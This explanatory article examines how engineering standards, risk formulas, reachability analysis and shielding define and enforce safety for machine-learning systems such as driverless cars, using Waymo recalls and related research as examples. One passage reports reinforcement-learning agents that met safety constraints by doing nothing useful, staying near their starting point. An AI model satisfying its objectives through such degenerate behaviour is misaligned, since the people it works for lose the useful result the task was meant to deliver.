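# What safety means for machine-learning systems, and how it differs from information security

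## The standards' definition of safety

In engineering, a system is safe if people can reasonably expect it not to injure anyone or damage property or the environment. Engineers developed the idea for aircraft, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, and now apply it to systems that contain machine learning, such as driverless cars and diagnostic software. Information security protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems, mostly against attackers, whereas a machine can be unsafe even when nobody is attacking it and all its parts are working.

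On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, an American robotaxi company, came up behind a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was at an angle, partly in the car's lane. Waymo's software predicted the pickup's motion wrongly, and the car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were slow and neither injured anyone. Waymo described the collisions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The only component the report lists is the software, which Waymo replaced in 444 cars, and it mentions no broken sensor or brake and no tampering. Waymo did not specify whether the part of the software that erred was a learned one, but developers of driverless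 cars commonly use machine learning to predict how other road users will move.

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to data. A *model*, in the case of a large neural network, is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. *Training* automatically adjusts those numbers to lower a *loss function*, which scores the model's errors on its training data. In supervised learning, the data include the right answers, such as the label "pedestrian" on a photograph. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data themselves, as when a language model learns to predict the next word. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out actions and receives rewards. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, stresses that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training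 data does not guarantee correct results on the images the model processes after release. A *learned component* is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training. In a car, the other parts include brakes, maps, hand-written code and sometimes a human driver.

### The wording and where it comes from

ISO/IEC 15026, a 1998 standard on software integrity levels from two international standards bodies, defines safety as the "expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state" dangerous to human life, health, property or the environment. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2024), part of an online handbook of systems engineering, still quotes the 1998 wording. ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the shared vocabulary of systems and software engineers, also includes the definition, and ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary of trustworthiness, has it in substance. The definition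 passed from TS 5723 into AI policy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) quotes TS 5723 in its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST writes that AI systems "should" not lead to such a state and omits the word "expectation", which is important to the definition.

People form expectations before an event, and they can have good grounds for expecting something that then does not happen. A crash therefore does not by itself prove that the car was unsafe the day before. A clean record does not prove that a car is safe, either, if nobody has examined how it would behave beside a pickup truck being towed at an angle. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) that freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely if ever certain. He says engineers can only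 assert it with a degree of confidence, which depends on the protective measures in place, the uncertainties they acknowledge and the assumptions they have made.

The standards define safety as an expectation about a system. A prediction model on a laptop endangers nobody, however bad its predictions, but it becomes dangerous when people or machines move heavy objects based on those predictions. Habli therefore treats safety as a property of the whole system in its setting, which for AI includes the other software, the hardware, the physical surroundings and the people who rely on the output.

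The definition specifies *defined conditions* because no machine can be expected to be safe everywhere. An aircraft is safe only in certain weather, and a robotaxi only on certain roads. Waymo had another recall in 2026 that involved such conditions. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, met a flooded stretch of road and drove into the water at reduced speed (The Next Web, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads the car might slow down for a flooded lane it had detected but not stop. While engineers worked on a permanent software repair, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service, restoring the expectation of safety by narrowing the conditions it applied to.

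Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law scholar at the University of Miami, object that defining safety for a given environment only works if something keeps the car within that environment. Older definitions implicitly relied on people to do this, such as a pilot who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits and respond tolerably when a sudden downpour pushes it outside them. They therefore leave the reference to a given environment out of their own definition.

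The system must not lead to an unacceptable *state*, meaning an arrangement of the machine and its surroundings at some moment, before any injury occurs. A car sliding through floodwater is in an unacceptable state whether or not it hits something, and the empty car in San Antonio counts against the system although the water hurt no one. Engineers can learn from such states long before they have enough injuries to count.

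*Endangered* is the vaguest word in the 1998 sentence. If danger means any possibility of harm, every moving car endangers somebody. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary for system-safety engineers, has the same problem with a common definition of "hazard" as a condition of the system that would cause an accident given some plausible state of the environment. Taken literally, that makes a routine airline flight a hazard, since the aircraft could meet a storm. The definition of safety needs some threshold for danger, which the 1998 sentence doesn't give. Critics also want its list of what must not be endangered to cover harms such as discrimination.

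The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a quality model for software products, instead defines safety as the "capability of a product under defined conditions to avoid a state" of danger, as quoted by arc42, a reference site for software architects. A capability is a feature of the product that somebody can test, unlike an expectation, which is a belief about the system that somebody has to justify. The standard's subdivisions of safety fit this reading. They include keeping operation within safe limits, recognising risky courses of events, warning of hazards, and reverting to a safe condition after a failure, as listed on the page *Safety* of a portal about the ISO/IEC 25000 series.

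The change also has drawbacks. A machine that is harmless only because its operators are careful can satisfy the older wording, since the expectation covers the operators too, but the product itself may not have the capability that the newer wording requires. A product can also have a capability and not exercise it when it is needed. A test can show that a car is able to stop for water without establishing how sure anyone should be that it will do so on a fast road at night.

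### Definitions in terms of risk

Safety engineers more often define safety in terms of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guide for people who write safety standards, defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in the electronics and software of road vehicles, defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that people judge unacceptable in its context according to "valid societal moral concepts". ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. ISO 21448 keeps the same definition of safety and adds hazards from *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do. These insufficiencies lead to dangerous behaviour when a particular *triggering condition* occurs. A pickup travelling backwards at an angle looks very much like an example of such a condition.

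Guide 51 defines *harm* as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. In the pickup example, this could be a bruised passenger or a dented truck, though ISO 26262 counts only physical harm to persons. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here a collision with another vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) describes how a hazard leads to harm. The hazard is latent while the car drives on an empty road. It becomes a hazardous event when the car behaves wrongly in a place where that matters, here by mispredicting just behind the pickup. Harm follows if nothing then brings the event under control.

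*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. On the account that Nolte and colleagues give, the probability depends on how often the wrong behaviour occurs, how much time the system spends in situations where it can do damage, and how likely someone or something is to rescue the situation. The simplest way to combine the two quantities is the expected value, which *Definitions and Terminology* traces to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711. If the possible accidents have probabilities $p_i$ and severities $s_i$, then

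$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

The glossary warns against overinterpreting the number. Deaths, polluted rivers and broken machinery may have no common unit, in which case their sum is meaningless and risk is a list of values. An average can also hide the rare catastrophes that worry safety engineers most.

*Tolerable risk* is the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. Waymo rated both factors low for the Phoenix collisions because such a towing arrangement is exceptionally rare and the impacts were mild. It still quickly released a software update, discussed the matter with the regulator on five dates and filed a recall. The small value of $R$ did not settle whether the risk was acceptable, which is a matter of judgement rather than measurement. Regulators sometimes set a criterion for that judgement. Under UN Regulation No. 157, an international rule for approving automated vehicles,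 a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk for road users is higher than with a competently and carefully driven manual car. Because this criterion compares overall risk, the two low-speed collisions in Phoenix are not enough to show whether Waymo's vehicles meet it.

### Absolute or graded

The two families of definition seem to disagree about whether safety is absolute. Under one, a system either leads to a dangerous state or it does not, while the other defines safety in terms of risk, which comes in degrees. Nolte and colleagues find the absolute notion widespread outside engineering. The Cambridge Dictionary, for example, defines safety as a state of being "not in danger or at risk". They think this notion does damage in regulation. No developer can foresee everything on a public road, and a car cautious enough to avoid all risk would hardly move, so a law that assumes absolute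 safety leaves manufacturers legally exposed or keeps the technology off the road.

The word "expectation" removes most of the conflict, because we can expect that something will not happen while accepting a small chance that it will. Airline passengers reasonably expect to land safely, yet the National Academies report cites a 2022 figure of 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights for jet airliners, or one in roughly 25,000 years of daily flying. Deciding how small the chance must be to justify the expectation amounts to deciding what risk is tolerable.

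A low estimate of risk based on thin evidence does not justify much of an expectation of safety. Koopman and Widen point out that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, a developer may expect the absence of unreasonable risk at launch even though that expectation is quite uncertain. The older wording can cover both the probability of danger and the quality of the grounds for believing it low. NIST's version, which has only a "should", is an absolute demand if read literally, although the surrounding text ranks risks by severity in the usual way.

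The National Academies committee calls it a common misconception that safety is binary. It also says safety is not absolute, since every system carries some risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on the setting. The same aircraft has different limits in commercial and military use, and the Wright brothers accepted a danger that no airline passenger would. Yet the committee also writes that engineers achieve safety once a system's risk is below the tolerable level, which is a yes-or-no test. The two statements are compatible if both the risk and the tolerable level can vary by degree, but a system counts as either safe or unsafe once someone has set that level.

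Koopman and Widen think that keeping risk below a threshold is too weak a test of safety. They object that carmakers tend to list hazards and reduce each one until its risk is no longer unreasonable, while ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risk (UL 4600 strongly recommends it). They think even a correct total would be insufficient, because an automated fleet could halve road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. Their *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite real cases. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis getting in their way, a count that later rose to 74, often because a car had stopped to avoid a crash it could not rule out. No one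 established that any of these incidents injured a person, but the cars had reduced their own risk by shifting some of it to people waiting for emergency help.

They address this by defining safety as satisfying a set of constraints. One constraint would normally be the absence of unreasonable risk. Others might limit the danger that particular groups face, or forbid the car from rolling through stop signs even if rolling through prevented some rear-end collisions.

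A decent reply to this is that "unreasonable" already refers to society's moral concepts, so a society that will not accept doubled pedestrian deaths can call that risk unreasonable without a new definition. Nolte and colleagues make a similar argument about harm, which they would widen to include violated values such as mobility or legality while keeping the technical formula for risk. Koopman and Widen anticipate this reply. They write that companies that treat a standard as a compliance exercise have every incentive to pick the cheapest reading of its terms, so the text has to state whatever its writers want from such companies. The two sides mostly agree on the concept itself, but Koopman and Widen's argument seems stronger as a prediction about how manufacturers read standards.

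### Safety and reliability

A system can be unsafe even when none of its parts fail. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes that the assumption that reliable parts make a system safe is false, though it is one of the most pervasive in engineering. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost during its descent to Mars. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown and switched off the descent engines. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact, so making either part more reliable would not have saved the craft.

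Reliability and safety are also separate properties in whole systems. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. Operators who ignore a procedure are unreliable, but they have sometimes prevented an accident by doing so. The two properties can even conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but each burst does more damage because it happens at a higher pressure.

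Leveson's simplest example is a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, but they could not stop the car in time. Two US crashes in 2024 were similar. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode struck a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles per hour. Three people died in total. According to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the circumstances were probably outside what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. These cases are less clear-cut than the pickup in Phoenix, because one driver was looking at the navigation screen and the other had been drinking, and the investigators blamed both for relying too much on the automation. But a tired, distracted or over-trusting driver is still part of the system whose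 safety is in question, and a reliability figure for the collision-avoidance unit would not account for the driver.

Leveson defines failure relative to a requirement, so nothing can fail where nobody has specified or assumed one. This matters for learned components because engineers give them examples or rewards in place of much of the written specification. By this definition, if no requirement covered a pickup travelling backwards and at an angle, Waymo's predictor did not fail in Phoenix and was still reliable when it made the same mistake again a few minutes later.

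## The mathematics of staying out of unacceptable states

Control engineers and computer scientists formalize the requirement that a system should not lead to a dangerous state. They describe the system and its surroundings at time $t$ by a *state* $x_t$, a list of numbers such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$ in one run of the system. Someone then has to specify a set $U$ of unacceptable states. For a car approaching a parked truck, $U$ could contain every state in which the distance is zero and the car is still moving. A run is safe if $x_t$ is outside $U$ at every time $t$, and the system is safe if no trajectory that can occur under the defined conditions enters $U$. Those conditions are expressed as a set of permitted starting states and a range of disturbances, such as patches of ice or gusts of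 wind.

### Safety and liveness properties

Staying out of $U$ is an example of a *safety property*, a term from the theory of computer programs. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes such a property as a stipulation that some "bad thing" does not happen while a program runs. Under the formal definition in *Safety and Liveness*, a set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), every run that violates a safety property has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. If a car hits the truck after nine seconds, a recording of those nine seconds proves the violation, but a recording of nine seconds without a collision doesn't rule one out in the tenth.

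A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the car reaches its destination. No finite recording can show a violation, because the car may still arrive later. With a deadline, as in "the car arrives within an hour", the requirement becomes a safety property, because a violation is visible once the hour is up. *Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) showed that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The theorem covers only properties that a single run either has or lacks, so it leaves out some security policies, such as keeping a secret, that depend on comparing several runs.

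A machine can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing useful, and learning systems sometimes end up doing this. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained an agent to cross a simulated island without stepping into the water. After early penalties for getting wet, it mostly moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start and did not reliably reach the goal. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, found that two rival methods produced drone controllers with safety guarantees covering long periods, but only because the drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

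Researchers can prevent this by setting *reach-avoid tasks*, in which the system must reach a goal without entering $U$. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) use these tasks in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar tasks. They assume that a system can never leave an unsafe state once it has entered one, which suits a collision better than a brief slide through floodwater.

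Some safety rules depend on the past, such as a ban on crossing a junction unless the light was green when the car arrived. Engineers can still express them with a set $U$ by including the relevant history in the state, in this case the light's colour when the car arrived. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this "the usual trick".

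### The safe set and the feasible set

A system that is outside $U$ now may be unable to stay outside it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore distinguishes the *safe set*, which contains all states outside $U$, from the smaller *feasible set*. A state belongs to the feasible set of a *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) if a system that starts there and follows the policy never enters $U$. The largest feasible set contains every state from which some policy can avoid $U$. Below, "the feasible set" means this largest set unless a particular policy is specified.

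A braking car shows how far apart the two sets can be. A car with speed $v$ and constant braking $a$ needs a distance of

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with braking of 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 m. Suppose the car is 30 m from the parked truck and has no room to steer around it. It has not crashed, so its state is in the safe set. Under full braking it will travel 17.5 m in the first second and 12.5 m in the next, and hit the truck at 10 m/s. The state left the feasible set when the truck was 40 m away, and since then no use of the brakes could have prevented the crash.

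This assumes that the software knows the distance. Let a learned sensor report 42 m when the truth is 38 m. According to the sensor the car has 2 m to spare, but it is already 2 m short, and even if it brakes at once it will hit the truck at about 4.5 m/s. If the sensor never overstates the distance by more than $e$ metres, the controller can protect itself by requiring

$$d_{\text{reported}} \ge \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

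With $e = 4$, the car must begin full braking by the time the reported distance falls to 44 m. Other errors also need margins. A car whose true speed is 21 m/s when the speedometer shows 20 needs 44.1 m to stop, so a 5% error in speed needs about as much margin as the 4 m error in distance. A half-second delay before the brakes act adds 10 m.

It is hard to prove a maximum error $e$ for a learned sensor. Engineers can measure its errors on test cases, but this only shows how often errors of each size occurred. *Conformal prediction*, a statistical method that Ma and colleagues apply to predictions of motion, turns such measurements into a margin with a stated probability of being large enough. If the errors from 999 test cases are sorted from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 900th, provided the next case is drawn from the same source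 as the test cases. The method works however the sensor was built. But the 90% applies to one new measurement, and a car takes many in a single approach. It also no longer holds if the car drives into fog and the test cases had none.

### Probabilities and expected costs

Random disturbances often make it impossible to guarantee that a system never enters $U$. The probabilistic version of the requirement limits the chance of entering it within a time horizon $T$:

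$$\Pr(x_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \delta.$$

The tolerable risk $\delta$ applies to the whole run, so it means little without a stated horizon. A limit of 0.1% on each step would be much weaker than the same limit on the whole run, because over 600 independent steps it allows about a 45% chance of failure. The formula also treats all states in $U$ alike, so a scraped bumper and a fatal crash need separate sets with separate limits.

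Research on safe reinforcement learning more often limits an average. The standard model of a learning agent is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c$, for example 1 for every step spent in $U$ and 0 for every other step. As Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the agent has to maximise its expected total reward subject to

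$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(x_t, a_t)\right] \le C,$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$ and $C$ is the limit. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number no larger than 1, gives later steps less weight. This formulation is popular partly because it is easy to combine with ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm puts a price on cost and subtracts it from the reward. It raises the price when the average cost is above $C$ and lowers it when the average is below.

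Very different behaviour can produce the same average. Without discounting, a limit of an average of 0.1 bad steps per episode (one run of the task) permits either one bad step in every ten episodes or 100 bad steps in one episode per thousand. The chance of entering $U$ in a given episode is 10% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

An engineer can remove the ambiguity by assigning a cost of 1 to only the first entry into $U$. The undiscounted expected cost then equals the probability of failure, but the discounted expected cost generally does not. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure at step 500 adds only about 0.0066 to the discounted cost, so a controller that was certain to fail then would still satisfy a limit of 0.01.

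The limits in published experiments can also be loose. Mani and colleagues set a limit of 1 in a driving simulation, which allows an agent to average about one collision per drive. They chose the limit for comparing algorithms and do not suggest it for real cars. A limit of zero would rule out bad steps altogether, but Hao and colleagues point out that violations then become rare, which leaves agents with little feedback to learn from.

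Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent can break a constraint at particular steps while still meeting it when all steps are added together. They require the constraint to hold at every step, and train a neural network to set a separate penalty weight (a Lagrange multiplier) for each state. They argue that a single weight for all states tends to make the agent too cautious where there is little danger and too bold where there is a lot.

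Hao and colleagues compared the two approaches on a braking problem much like the one above. They trained controllers to stop in front of an obstacle and tested each from 15 combinations of starting distance and speed. Of four methods that limit expected cost, three produced controllers that could not stop in time from at least one starting point. The fourth method's controller always stopped in time, but scored on average 39% worse than the best possible controller on a measure that penalises hard or jerky braking and leftover speed. Their own method, which learns how much danger lies ahead of each state, produced a controller that always stopped in time and scored within about 1% of the best possible.

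On four harder simulated navigation tasks, their method had violation rates between 0.3% and 4.9%. The expected-cost method that had always stopped in the braking problem had rates between 4.8% and 50%. This is good evidence that an agent benefits from looking ahead, but learning a feasible set does not guarantee that the agent will stay inside it. Another method that learns feasible regions had a violation rate of 84% on the racing-car task.

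### Reachability analysis

*Reachability analysis* computes the feasible set from a model of how the system moves, working backwards from $U$. Engineers first find the states from which the system may enter $U$ within one time step whatever action it takes, and add them to $U$. They repeat this with the enlarged set until it stops growing or they reach the chosen horizon. The states outside the final set form the feasible set.

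In the braking example with one-second steps, the first pass adds the state "12.5 m away at 15 m/s", because even full braking ends in an impact a second later. The second pass adds "30 m away at 20 m/s", because full braking from there leads to the state added in the first pass. No pass adds "40 m away at 20 m/s".

In practice engineers usually compute a number for each state, which shows how large the margin is. They choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside $U$ and negative outside, and solve

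$$V(x) = \max\Big\{h(x),\; \min_{u}\,\max_{w}\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f$ gives the next state, $u$ is the controller's action and $w$ is a disturbance. $V(x)$ is the worst future value of $h$ if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as the model allows. The feasible set consists of the states with $V(x) \le 0$.

Engineers must use judgement to set the range of $w$. If they assume that any oncoming driver may swerve at any moment, hardly any state on a two-lane road is feasible, but if they assume that nobody swerves, the analysis will be wrong when a driver does.

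Solving for $V$ on a grid becomes impractical as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) needed six variables, because a car that swerves on a slippery road can skid as well as collide, so it estimated $V$ from data instead. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car, which yielded about 4.4 million samples after the researchers added mirrored and shifted copies. In the estimate, the infeasible region in front of an obstacle grows as the car's speed rises from 10 to 12 to 15 m/s.

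Jiang and colleagues then trained steering controllers in simulation. They penalized some for leaving the estimated feasible set and others based only on their present state. Neither kind hit the obstacle in any test run. But the best method that used the feasible set always got the car past the obstacle and back to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. A variant with a simpler rule for adjusting the weight of the penalty did this in 90% of runs, and the controllers trained without the feasible set did it in only 70%.

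The researchers also tested a forward-looking controller in a real car, at about 15 m/s on a slippery track. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for a more conventional planner. Both stayed inside the estimated feasible set, so the test shows a smoother manoeuvre, not an avoided crash. The estimate comes with no guarantee, especially in states the drivers never visited.

Engineers can also run the analysis forwards to check a controller. Ma and colleagues did this without assuming that the true dynamics are known. They trained a neural network to predict the next state and used it to predict whole trajectories. They then used conformal prediction to draw a region around each predicted state, large enough to cover the likely prediction error, and checked whether any region overlapped $U$. In one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, their controllers had a high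 guaranteed probability of safety for at least 50 steps, while controllers from five earlier methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20.

"High" is relative here. The guarantee allows 10% for prediction errors, and a further 5% and about 3 percentage points because the researchers checked only a sample of 2,000 starting states. Even if all 2,000 pass, the guaranteed probability is

$$(1 - 0.03) \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.83.$$

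The true probability may be much higher. Still, a guarantee of 83% over 50 steps is nowhere near the standard of commercial aviation.

### Shielding

A *shield* is one of several safeguards that engineers can put around a learned component. It is a program that checks each action a learned policy proposes, works out the possible next states, and allows the action only if all of them are in the feasible set.

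Suppose the car is 50 m from the truck at 20 m/s and the policy chooses an action once a second. Holding the speed would put the car 30 m away at 20 m/s, so the shield blocks it. The shield also blocks braking at 2 m/s², which would leave 31 m at 18 m/s, when the car would need 32.4 m to stop. Braking at 3 m/s² would leave 31.5 m at 17 m/s, when the car would need only 28.9 m, so the shield allows this and any harder braking. Every state in the feasible set has at least one action that keeps the car in the set, so a shield that is active from the start always has an action it can allow. If someone switches the shield on only when the car is 30 m away and still moving at 20 m/s, no available action is safe.

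Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend the idea to systems in which an action can have several outcomes. They first compute $\beta(s)$, the smallest achievable probability of ever entering $U$ from each state $s$. It equals 1 inside $U$, and everywhere else it satisfies

$$\beta(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. The obvious way to solve this is to start with zero everywhere outside $U$ and apply the equation repeatedly. That approaches the answer from below and so understates the danger if it stops early. The authors use a variant that gives an upper bound.

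The shield then gives the agent a risk budget, which starts at $\delta$. With every action, the agent has to divide the budget among the possible next states. The probability-weighted average of the shares must not exceed the budget, and no state may receive less than its $\beta$. Suppose the budget is 5%, and an action leads to state A with a probability of 90% and to state B with a probability of 10%. If the smallest achievable risk from B is 20%, B uses up 2 percentage points of the budget, and A's share can be at most 3/0.9, or about 3.3%. If the smallest achievable risk from B is 60%, B would use up 6 points, so the agent cannot choose the action every time, but it may still choose at random between that action and a safer one, taking the riskier one only occasionally.

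Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that an agent under this shield keeps its chance of entering $U$ within the limit both during and after training. Agents trained with a limit on expected cost usually have to violate it while they learn where it lies. The researchers tested the shield in small simulated worlds with limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even with the coins left out of the safety calculation, since coins do not affect whether a ghost catches the player. The shielded agents stayed within the limits throughout and earned more reward than two expected-cost methods. They learned more slowly than unshielded agents, especially in a task where the safe route was over a bridge rather than directly through lava.

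### What the calculations need

Reachability analysis and shielding both require someone to write down $U$. For the car and the truck, $U$ takes one line, and in Pac-Man it is the set of states in which a ghost has caught the player. Jiang and colleagues needed one formula for overlapping rectangles and another for skidding. For many machine-learning tasks, nobody knows how to write such a formula, which is often why people use examples or rewards instead.

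The controller also has to observe the state. If a shield receives a reading of 42 m when the true value is 38 m, it can approve actions that lead to a collision even though its calculations are correct. Jiang and colleagues leave imperfect estimates of the state to future work.

Finally, the designer has to know the dynamics, at least within limits. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows every transition probability that matters for safety. They call this a strong assumption, though most work on shielding makes it. On a surface as slippery as Jiang and colleagues' test track, a car can brake at only about 3 m/s², so at 20 m/s it needs about 68 m to stop. A shield computed for braking at 5 m/s² would let the car get much too close to an obstacle before braking. The dynamics also include what other people do. A shield that relied on the same wrong prediction as Waymo's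 software in Phoenix would have let the car drive into the towed pickup.

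## Which harms the definition covers

Under the 1998 definition, a system must not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The same list appears in *Mitigating AI Risk*, guidance from the US Department of Homeland Security for operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. How much the list covers depends on how people interpret each item.

### Life, health, property and the environment

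Death is the easiest harm to interpret. The definition covers the death of humans only, but Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk of What* that engineers often count harm to animals when they assess environmental damage.

The wording does not limit *health* to the body, and a psychotic episode damages health in any ordinary sense. Safety engineers have nevertheless concentrated on physical injury. Fearnley and colleagues explain this partly by the field's history, since it developed between the 1950s and the 1980s around systems that followed fixed rules in a single industry and could do little other damage. Engineers considered people's mental states mainly as causes of accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display overloads a pilot and slows their reactions. Some laws now cover psychological harm as well. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical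 or psychological".

*Property* clearly includes cars and buildings. A European draft standard, discussed below, also gives data as an example, so on that reading a program that wiped a hospital's records would damage property. It is less clear whether money counts. A trading program that loses its owner's savings damages nothing physical, and the National Academies committee, which limits safety to "tangible hazards", would presumably exclude that loss. Counting the savings as property would make a great deal of bad business software unsafe.

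An oil leak from a data centre's backup generators would endanger the *environment* in the way the definition describes. The centre's carbon emissions fit the definition less well, because they come from normal operation and add slightly to a harm that builds up over decades from millions of sources. It is therefore hard to identify a state in which this system endangers the climate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) mentions the environmental effects of heavy computing, but as one of several risks that AI shares with other software.

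The list leaves out discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to institutions. A hiring program that rejects women endangers none of the four items, and neither do false stories that weaken trust in elections. The definition does cover some consequences of these harms, such as when a biased program endangers a patient's health by denying them treatment. NIST keeps this narrow definition of safety and counts threats to civil liberties, organisations and society under the broader category of AI risk.

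### The European wording

The European Union's AI Act has a longer list. Article 3(49), which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
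- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is meant to help companies comply with the Act. A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it for *providers*, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee took its definition of harm from ISO/IEC Guide 51 and widened it to include any interference with fundamental rights, even if the victim suffers no loss and never finds out, as when someone reads another person's private data without consent. It also removed damage to property and the environment from the definition, so such damage now counts only when it can injure people or interfere with their rights.

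If a robot burns down an empty warehouse, this could be a serious incident under the Act, but it is a harm under the draft only if it affects someone's health or rights. The difference may be small in practice, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to property.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not fix the levels, so each provider has to judge what society would accept from its product. This is especially awkward for *absolute rights*, which the draft defines as rights that nobody may limit under any circumstances, because it is hard to see what rate of violations would be acceptable.

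In early December 2026 prEN 18228 is still a draft. On 7 May it entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. The edition from DIN, the German standards body, titled *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 September to 11 November. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards, under which a draft that does well at the enquiry can skip the final vote, with the comments held over for the next version. If that happens here, the present wording could become the standard with few changes. Companies that follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

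### The dispute over scope

The National Academies committee limits itself to physical harm. It calls the concerns of the wider AI safety debate "broader and less well defined", but adds that they may still deserve urgent attention. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI safety much more broadly, as helping to ensure that AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

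The best argument for the narrow scope is that engineers know how to work with it. They can observe and count physical injuries, and hardly anyone disputes that injuries are bad. But harm to democracy develops slowly and depends on politics and culture as well as on the software, so engineers cannot tell how likely it is by testing a model's outputs. A very wide definition also gives safety engineers work they are not trained for. Fearnley and colleagues cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also being responsible for preventing discrimination. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, an attendee at an industry meeting worries that people will dismiss all of AI safety as partisan if it combines content moderation with the prevention of bioweapons.

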